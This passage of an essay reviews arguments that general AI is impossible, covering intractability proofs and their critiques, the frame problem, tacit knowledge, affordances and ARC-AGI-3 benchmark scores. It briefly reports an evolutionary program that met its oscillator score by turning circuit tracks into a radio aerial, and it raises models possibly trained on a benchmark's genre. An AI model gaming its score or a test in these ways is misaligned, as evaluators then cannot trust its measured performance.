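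Landgrebe and Smith would reject this comparison, because they think people do something that models can't. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. A driver who meets a horse on a motorway for the first time slows down and gives it room, though nobody has trained her for that event and she hasn't modelled the horse's nervous system.

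But she has had a lot of other preparation. She knows that animals bolt when they are frightened, that heavy objects are dangerous to hit, and that the car behind may not stop in time. She has spent years among moving things, with a brain that evolution had already shaped. A newborn baby would not know what to do. Her success shows that experience of some situations can help with very different ones, which is what the designers of learning machines are trying to achieve.

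Landgrebe and Smith argue that a learning machine couldn't do the same because people can't find the right program, either by writing equations or by training a network on examples. They say no set of examples represents a world that keeps changing. As materialists, they can't argue instead that the driver's mind is more than physical.

The argument that a limited sample of a changing world can never prepare a learner for what comes next threatens to rule out human intelligence as well. Human brains evolved in environments without motorways, and each child learns from a limited number of events, yet people learn to drive on motorways. The world must therefore contain enough regularity for some physical learner to use. This doesn't prove that engineers can build such a learner, because human brains may rely on inherited structure or ways of learning that nobody has yet reproduced.

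Landgrebe and Smith think that animals learn differently from machines, which merely run an algorithm that optimises a function. Rapaport asks why nobody could develop a computable theory of animal learning. He suggests, following Turing, that an AI might have to grow up in human society as a child does. He also notes that the book's case against language machines is mainly a case against fitting statistical models to samples, and he compares it to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which doesn't rule out a rocket. Other methods exist, such as programs that reason with explicit rules, and engineers can combine them with trained networks.

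Landgrebe and Smith accept that failures on tests don't prove AGI impossible, and they criticise many existing AI tests as unreliable. They predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. A language model can produce a passable limerick about a left-handed plumber stuck in a lift in Gdańsk, even though very probably no one has written that request before.

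Critics who say complex systems cannot be modelled may mean that machines will fail in truly new kinds of situations. Experiments can test that prediction for particular machines, but a failure would show only that those machines had not learned enough. To rule out every future machine, a critic would need to show a limit on learning that applies to every method.

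## The claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no method of learning, including those not yet invented, could produce a human-like machine in a realistic time. They accept computationalism, so they agree that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they deny that anyone could find it by learning from data. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the difficulty of a computable problem is more than a practical matter, and that the resources a computation needs bear on computationalism and on how anyone can learn from experience.

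### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. The class NP contains those for which someone with the right evidence can check a "yes" answer efficiently. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a completed grid is quick to check but may take a lot of trial and error to find.

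Suppose you are choosing party guests from 100 friends, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carla". You can quickly check whether a guest list meets all the conditions, but there are 2^100 possible lists. Any problem in NP can be translated into a set of conditions like these, so a method that efficiently solved every such set could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. A problem with this property is NP-hard. In the early 1970s, researchers found that many problems they already believed to be intractable were as hard as this one. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), this helped establish NP-hardness as a sufficient reason for calling a problem intractable.

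That practice relies on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that P and NP are different. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If the conjecture is true, no method is efficient for every set of conditions, but many sets are easy. For example, an efficient method exists if no condition mentions more than two friends. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

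### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in particular situations. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, unlike text scraped from the internet. She can use any method of machine learning, present or future, at no cost. A program that would meet her goal is also guaranteed to exist.

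Each situation s is a string of n bits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation, a smaller set B_s contains the behaviours that people might show. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), with s drawn from the distribution D of situations.

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

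The standard looks extremely low. If people might show 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation, a random choice is human-like 0.5% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program would need to be human-like only 0.51% of the time. The engineer's method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success, δ(n), like the margin, doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such easy conditions so that, if the problem was still intractable, the real one would be at least as hard.

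### The proof

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a label y that is either 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

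The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. In the second, even the best program does barely better than guessing. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, for instance, it would beat a coin toss by at most 1 in 2^100. Although the two cases are very different, telling them apart is hard because the number of programs to consider doubles with every extra bit of length. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that the problem is intractable.

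They then argue that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as what a person did. Set the size limit K equal to k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the program with the best score.
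4. If a perfect program exists, M should find one that clearly beats chance. If no program can beat chance, M can't find one. The best score therefore almost always reveals which case is true.
5. This would be an efficient way to solve an intractable problem, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like until somebody tests it rigorously. They conclude the same about substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make the pieces and put them together would be an efficient way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

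### Whose behaviour is it?

In the second step of the proof, M receives labels that need not resemble anything a person would do. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. The informal problem is to learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes a method that can learn from data with any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on other data without contradiction.

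Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at have regularities that random dots lack. Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses none of this structure, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done so successfully since 2012.

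Guerzhoy gives an even simpler case, deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can calculate the average for each example and put the dividing line between the brightest image labelled "dark" and the darkest labelled "bright". If the averages are spread evenly, a thousand examples will typically leave only about 0.2% of images in the gap where the program could misclassify them.

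Cryptography provides rules that no efficient learner is likely to find. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. A rule could combine each text with a secret 256-bit key, apply the function, and use the first bit of the result as the label. With the key, a short program can label every text correctly and almost instantly. Without it, the labels look like coin tosses. Trying every key at 10^18 keys per second would take more than 10^51 years, and the security of such functions rests on the belief that there is no practical shortcut.

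Both rules are easy to compute, but only the brightness rule is easy to learn. The theorem shows that, under the usual assumptions about intractability, no efficient method can learn every rule an efficient program can follow. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. A conclusion about AI would also require showing that human behaviour is more like the hash function than like brightness. Without that step, the argument resembles calling a particular party's guest list intractable because the general problem is NP-hard, even though each condition mentions only two friends.

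The engineer's ideal conditions don't guarantee that the real problem is at least as hard as hers. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on any data.

The low standard also makes it hard to support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail it. Suppose a behaviour is a reply of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, which allows about 10^143 possible replies. If a trillion of them would be human-like answers to some question, a random reply has about one chance in 10^131 of being one of them. A chatbot that gave a human-like answer to only one question in a thousand would beat chance by an enormous factor, and its margin over chance, about 0.001, is not negligible for situations a thousand bits long. Strictly, the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite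 test can refute it. But the studies that van Rooij and colleagues cite about existing systems found that they depart from human behaviour under careful testing, which is very different from doing no better than chance.

### Can the proof be repaired?

A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary because people can follow any procedure, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy doubts this. People have little working memory, so they need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may be much easier when the data includes these intermediate steps. The procedures may also resemble existing computer code, which the training data could include. Nobody could predict messages encrypted with a secret random pad if the data omitted the pad, but this is hardly an interesting limit on AI.

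The formula in AI-by-Learning also averages over situations. A program could fail on every encrypted message and still pass easily if it did well in ordinary conversation, so a few unlearnable kinds of human behaviour wouldn't make the whole problem intractable.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and an argument about the data that people actually produce. Rapaport raised a similar difficulty about proofs that cognition is uncomputable, which need an exact definition of cognition.

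Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though Guerzhoy's paper has since come out in the same journal as theirs. In a Radboud University article about a later paper with Guest, van Rooij repeats that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", and says that even astronomical resources wouldn't get companies close. "Never" goes further than the few decades mentioned in 2024, and van Rooij cites their previous research to support it.

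They have a better case against people who call AGI inevitable. The existence of a suitable program doesn't mean that anyone has a practical way to find it, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### What a learner has to assume

A learner can learn from a limited number of examples only if it favours some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. This preference is called its inductive bias. A learner needs one because no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

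There are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string. If a learner has seen the correct answers for six strings, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it will get both right under one rule, one right under two rules and neither right under the remaining rule. Its average score across the four rules is 50%, the same as guessing.

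Suppose that in all six examples the answer was the string's first bit. A learner that prefers simple rules will predict that this continues. The theorem allows that preference and implies only that it improves predictions in worlds where simple rules are common and worsens them in others. As Guerzhoy notes, following Hume, whether learning from experience works depends on the universe we live in. Someone who argues that it can't work for a machine therefore needs evidence about this universe.

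However, a preference for short programs is not enough. It is unsurprising that nobody can learn a typical rule for 100-bit strings, since it has no pattern and would take about 2^100 bits to write down. But the hash rule is also unlearnable, even though it is short. Hirahara's result is in this respect more troubling than the no-free-lunch theorem, because it applies even when a compact, efficient and perfect program exists.

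Engineers can build in a more specific bias. Suppose a network layer takes in an image of 100 × 100 pixels and has 10,000 units. If every pixel connects to every unit, the layer has 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional network instead slides a small pattern detector across the image. A detector that covers 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights, which the network reuses at every position. This builds in the assumption that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. The assumption suits photographs but would be useless for scrambled images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias as well suited to general intelligence, but knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

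People's intuitions about what is learnable can also be wrong. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, suggests that the success of GPT-3, a larger model than the one they had tried, may have refuted this. He finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models reduce to claims about what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when the arguments seem to be about something else.

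### General relative to what?

If every learner needs a bias, no learner can be general in the sense of being good at everything. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system general without specifying a range of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. One measure of the generality of a system A is

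G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with the task τ drawn from a distribution μ.

Here Π is the system's score on a task and B is its budget of time, memory, data and other resources. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on office tasks and 0.1 on carpentry. Its average is 0.865 if nine tasks in ten are office work, but 0.185 if nine in ten are carpentry. If a critic can choose any mixture of tasks, the system's guaranteed average is its score on its worst task.

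Majumdar applies the same reasoning to people, who find conversation easy but routinely fail at arithmetic that is trivial for a computer. Their competence fits the environment and culture they grew up in. In these terms, Hassabis calls human intelligence general and LeCun calls it specialised because they assume different budgets, and a person can be general under one budget but not the other.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can make a general system stop counting as general, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, and the system fails on 1%. The change would have to raise its failure rate by more than four percentage points.

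A further result is that no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is general. This doesn't rule out general systems, and examiners could still test a system on a sample of tasks, as medical schools test doctors on a sample of patients.

None of this rules out general-purpose AI as defined at the start, because "a wide range of distinct cognitive tasks" doesn't have to include every mathematically possible task. Two people who disagree about whether a machine is general may therefore have different tasks in mind.

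### Would the theorem forbid childhood?

Children learn to talk, make jokes and apologise from a few years of experience. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, so a child's brain must be running some learning procedure, which evidently produces human-like behaviour with modest resources. They also let the engineer freely use any possible learning method, so she could choose the child's. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, that method would fail too.

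One reply is that children don't start from nothing, since evolution has given them brains that are ready to learn a language. But this inherited structure is an inductive bias, which a machine could in principle have too. Another reply is that children learn by taking part in life, not by studying a list of situations and responses. That would limit the theorem to machines that learn passively, and a machine can also act, ask questions and see what happens. Guerzhoy's objection offers a simpler explanation, which is that children's way of learning suits human behaviour, though it would be useless for finding the key to a hash function.

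Appealing to evolution also raises the question of how evolution found such a good learner. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing them is intractable assuming that P and NP differ, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and we notice only because we are its result. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

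A less drastic possibility is that producing such creatures was never intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues could add that evolution didn't face the same problem as an engineer. An engineer has to match behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had no target to copy, and whatever humans ended up doing became human behaviour. The distinction is fair, but it helps the case for general-purpose AI, which doesn't have to copy human behaviour either.

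### Routes that need no imitation

In AI-by-Learning, a program is scored by how well it matches what people do, but a system can be competent without matching them. For example, a program can learn to prove theorems by sending each attempt to a proof checker and learning from the result, without any record of how a mathematician would prove them. Its proofs may look strange to a mathematician and still be valid. Learning by trial and error also has intractable worst cases, but a critic would again have to show that the tasks people care about are among them.

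Brain emulation avoids the problem in a different way. The engineer has to work out a suitable program from situations and behaviour alone, whereas someone who scanned a brain would have direct evidence of how it works inside. The obstacles to emulation are missing measurements and cost, and the theorem implies nothing about either.

Engineers can also write part of a system by hand or give a learner explanations as well as examples. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers any means of producing the AI, but their formal problem provides only samples of behaviour. Explanations can greatly expand what is learnable. For example, no practical learner could learn the hash rule from examples alone, but a person who knew the key could teach it in a minute.

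## Common sense, tacit knowledge and knowing what matters

People have never put most of their everyday knowledge into words. For example, nobody tells a child that a mug stays blue when someone carries it across the room. Many critics of AI think machines will always lack this unspoken knowledge. Some argue that there is too much of it for a machine to search, and others that nobody could ever give it to a machine.

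### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were using logic to let programs work out what an action would change when they ran into what they called the frame problem. Suppose a kitchen robot has stored the facts that a mug is on the table, that the mug is blue and that the window is shut. Its programmers give it the rule that when it carries an object to a place, the object is then at that place. The robot carries the mug to the sink and deduces that the mug is at the sink. But it can't deduce that the mug is still blue or the window still shut, because in logic a fact about one moment implies nothing about the next unless a rule connects them.

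The programmers could add a rule for everything that an action leaves alone, such as "carrying an object does not change its colour". With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, they would need close to 100,000 of these rules. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published a more economical method, which needs only one rule for each kind of fact F:

F is true after an action if and only if the action makes F true, or F was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

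The robot now needs 1,000 rules. It can deduce that the window is still shut, because carrying a mug isn't on the list of actions that open windows. This solves the logical problem wherever programmers can list everything that might change each fact, but in a real kitchen they can't. Carrying the mug also moves the tea inside it, and the robot may spill the tea and stain the carpet.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that a wider version of this difficulty arises in thinking generally, because any belief may be relevant to any other. When the robot decides which mug to wash first, it can usually ignore the railway timetable, but not if one of the mugs was a present from an aunt who is arriving on the next train. Fodor pointed out that even botany could in principle be relevant to astronomy, if somebody found the connection. He added that how much we should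 trust a belief depends on all our beliefs together, for instance on which overall theory is simplest.

A program that considered its beliefs one at a time could miss the point about the aunt, since neither the timetable nor the present matters alone. But a robot with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to consider and more than 10^17 groups of three. Telling it to skip the irrelevant combinations doesn't help if it has to examine each one to find out whether it is relevant. In a 1984 essay, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that is still adding irrelevant facts to a list of things to ignore when a bomb goes off.

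People solve Fodor's problem only partly. A man can hear a forecast of rain at breakfast and leave without his umbrella. Scientists do connect remote facts, but it can take thousands of them many decades. A machine that matched people would therefore also miss many relevant connections. Fodor concluded that nobody understood how minds do this kind of thinking, but that doesn't prove that no machine could do it.

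Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can pick out relevant information without a stated rule for relevance. At each layer, a transformer gives the tokens it has read so far weights that determine how much each one influences the processing of the current token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight of token j for token i is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l).

Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers that the network computes from the two tokens. Training adjusts how it computes them, so that useful tokens get large weights. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. To interpret both versions correctly, a reader has to know that a container must be larger than its contents. Language models now usually get both right, although no programmer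 gave them a rule about containers.

A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs to compare, which modern chips can do largely in parallel. Training spread the knowledge about containers through the network's weights, which take part in processing every text, so the model doesn't have to look it up as a separate entry. This undermines the assumption that a machine has to go through its beliefs one by one, although models still miss things that matter.

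### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s while teaching at MIT, thought the frame problem came from treating the mind as a store of facts and rules. When a woman walks into her kitchen, her purposes, habits and upbringing have already made some things stand out. She notices the full mug at the edge of the table but not the wallpaper, without first listing neutral facts and calculating which of them matter.

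Dreyfus argued that rules couldn't produce this sense of the situation. "Keep to your lane" has exceptions for fallen branches, ambulances and police directions, and the exceptions have exceptions, because a driver shouldn't swerve round a branch if a cyclist is beside her. A rule about when to apply the first rule would need another rule about when to apply it. At some point the driver has to see what to do without relying on another rule.

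In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver first changes gear at the speed her instructor told her, later goes by the sound of the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking. The brothers also had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers, heard at about one a second, while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that strong players don't need much conscious calculation to find good moves, though it was an informal test of one player. It also doesn't rule out that Kaplan's brain was following rules unconsciously.

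Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts as symbols and give the computer rules for manipulating them. Its supporters assumed that the mind follows formal rules, or at least that formal rules could capture everything people know. Dreyfus rejected both assumptions, and his scepticism about that research held up well. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2007 Dreyfus said that he had won and his opponents had given up.

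A neural network also runs on a computer that follows rules exactly, but these rules are about multiplying and adding numbers, not about lanes or ambulances. Dreyfus recognised this difference, and by the late 1980s he and Stuart regarded neural networks as a serious alternative that didn't depend on the assumptions he had attacked. They still doubted whether a network would respond to new situations as a person would. To do so, it would have to treat situations as similar when people do, and they suspected that this might require something like a human brain, with human needs and a human body.

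Every learner faces this problem of finding a suitable inductive bias. The brothers may have been right that a network needs a lot of built-in structure to generalise as people do. But their suggestion about how much it needs was a conjecture, which experiments with networks can test.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle α while travelling at speed v can keep her balance by steering along a curve of radius

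r = v²/(g tan α),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres a second, a lean of 5 degrees requires a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and a lean of 10 degrees requires one of about 14 metres. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland drew on Polanyi and Dreyfus in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). The older argument that he revived has four steps:

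1. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into words.
3. Nobody can program a computer with knowledge that they can't put into words.
4. No computer can therefore have human intelligence.

Machine learning challenges step 3. Go players often can't explain why a move feels right, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play well enough to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Fjelland discussed this success but replied that a board game is an idealised world with fixed rules. He argued that computers will never have general intelligence because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. This argument differs from the one above because it depends on how people acquire their knowledge, and it would still apply if they could put all of it into words.

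The computer scientist Peter Denning returns to the older argument in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. He calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical form it can process, and Denning holds that tacit knowledge resists being put into such a form. For example, a virtuoso violinist can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

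Denning's historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to build a database of common sense. After 40 years it had 25 million entries. Denning observes that even this didn't give expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) enough background to be experts. He concludes that much expert knowledge can't be expressed in statements. Alternatively, people may be able to state the knowledge, but there is far too much of it to write down. Either way, Cyc's history is a strong reason not to build common sense by hand, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that learn without anyone writing the facts down for them.

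The representation problem confuses describing a skill in words with recording it as data. A violinist may be unable to describe what she does, but a standard digital recording stores her playing as 44,100 numbers a second for each channel. A machine learning system can look for patterns in such recordings even if neither the violinist nor the engineers can name them. Recognising faces was another of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge. People can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say how, and software now recognises faces after training on labelled photographs. The labels name the people but don't explain how their faces differ.

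Denning himself says that neural networks will form a machine tacit knowledge that people can't understand. If so, machines can have knowledge that nobody can put into words, and the representation problem can't be a general barrier. Denning might answer that the machine's tacit knowledge will always be different from ours. He describes people and machines as "aliens across an uncrossable divide", and he worries that machines unable to read our unstated intentions will be hard to control. But two systems can share an ability even if they work differently, as when a program plays the violin by a method unfamiliar to us.

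He also argues that the context of a conversation has no end, since every assumption in it depends on earlier conversations, which depended on others before them. But if understanding a remark required tracing that whole history, people couldn't understand each other either. Someone who gets a message saying "lovely weather" from a friend camping in a storm can recognise the sarcasm without knowing how the convention arose.

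The argument is stronger for skills that leave few traces in the available data. A sound recording doesn't directly measure how hard a violinist presses the bow, and a recipe doesn't convey how dough should feel. Engineers can add sensors or let a robot practise, so these gaps aren't a barrier in principle, but they may be expensive to fill. Denning adds that a robot couldn't grasp how a musician feels while playing, but this concerns experience more than performance.

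### Uses that no list contains

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for any system that only runs algorithms, because such a system can't take advantage of new possibilities as organisms can. They call these possibilities "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object or situation allows a particular creature to do. An engine block is part of a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. They say nobody could list all its uses in advance, because the uses depend on people's goals and on what else is around, and no rule leads from one use to the next. An algorithm, they think, can only work with possibilities that somebody has already defined.

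The claim about lists is plausible. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted that people would use paper clips to press the reset buttons on routers. But it doesn't follow that a program couldn't discover such a use, because a program doesn't need a list of everything it might find. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a number of any size is prime without storing a list of primes.

Roli and colleagues could make the stronger claim that no algorithm could even generate all the uses one by one. Mathematics has sets like this. Turing's proof about the halting problem implies that no program can list every program that runs forever without also including some that stop. But a program can easily find as many that run forever as you like, for example by looking for programs whose first instruction is to repeat that instruction. A machine that couldn't find every use of an engine block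 might still find a great many, and people don't find every use either.

Some sets are even harder to list. One example is the set of strings that can't be printed by any program shorter than the string itself. Any program that keeps listing new strings will eventually list one that isn't in this set. To rule out discovery by machines, Roli and colleagues would have to show that new uses form a set of this kind, and that people can still find them reliably. Neither claim follows from the fact that nobody can write a complete list of uses.

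A search program has also found a use for circuit-board tracks that its makers hadn't thought of. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which an evolutionary program was used to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program tested different connections between transistors, kept the circuits that scored best and varied them. Some of the successful circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of producing their own. The program relied on physical circuits to find what worked, as an animal relies on the physical world when it discovers a tool by trying things out. This comparison is a reply to a critic who says that the novelty came from the circuits and not from the program.

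People had chosen the score that the circuits were optimised for, whereas Roli and colleagues stress that organisms have goals of their own. In related work, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues introduced the term "relevance realization" for the way a creature continually picks out what matters from far more than it could consider. In a 2024 paper, Jaeger, Vervaeke and others argue that this process isn't computational, because an algorithm needs a well-defined problem and something must first turn the ill-defined world into one. They think living things can do this because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a computer has nothing at stake.

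A program can also change how it represents a problem by dropping a description that predicts badly and trying another. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that people gave the program its standard for judging descriptions. But evolution gave people many of their own standards, and they can still reframe problems. The need to survive may explain why an animal looks for food, but it doesn't show that only something with that need can work out how to get food. A general-purpose AI could take its goals from its users. If somebody asks it to open a coconut with whatever is in the garage, it has to notice that the engine block could be used to crack the shell, but it doesn't have to want the coconut itself.

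### A test without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet created the ARC series of reasoning tests, released a set of games that come without instructions. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each is played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players must work out what the keys do, what the shapes represent and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players must rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity.

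The score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the machine takes, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A machine that took 100 actions where the baseline is 10 would get 1%. But the testers stop a machine after about five times the human number of actions, so even a slow success earns roughly 4%. Later levels count for more. A total close to zero therefore means that the machine failed to complete most levels, not just that it was slow.

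The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline also uses only players who completed the level, which makes it harder for machines to match.

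Scores have risen very quickly, but they come from two set-ups. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older material when the record gets long.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Same minimal interface for all models | With the provider's memory features |
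|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The launch figure comes from a revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, measured against a stricter human baseline. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% between March and July.

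The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% and 38.3%. They may not cover the same games, because 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different set-ups. With the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

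Chollet rules out harnesses designed for these games but accepts general settings available to every customer. In an earlier experiment with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored zero on another with or without the harness, so the researchers' strategy didn't transfer. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy for the games, and Astra scored at least 96.7% with it at every level of reasoning effort, including none. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems more appropriate for comparing a machine with people, since the human players didn't lose their train of thought after every move.

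ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes also show how it picked out what was relevant. A frame has 4,096 cells, but one note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing, all facts that nobody had told the model to track.

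Practice on similar games may explain some of the progress. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, where a Gemini model used the correct code for the colours although its instructions didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on the genre but don't prove it. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later.

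The very low early scores may also have made machines look worse at discovering rules than they were. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than machines. The copies were approximate, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that part of the original gap came from the need to see and reason about space.

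In March 2026, someone could have cited these games as evidence that machines could never work out for themselves what matters. Astra's results make that position hard to defend for games of this kind. Roli and colleagues could still reply that a game with a few possible actions and fixed rules is nothing like a garage full of objects with unforeseen uses. ARC Prize agrees that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

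## Whether intelligence needs a body

GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things out, but only on a grid of coloured cells. Many critics think a system needs a physical body to be generally intelligent. They make three claims with very different consequences.

### What a body might be for

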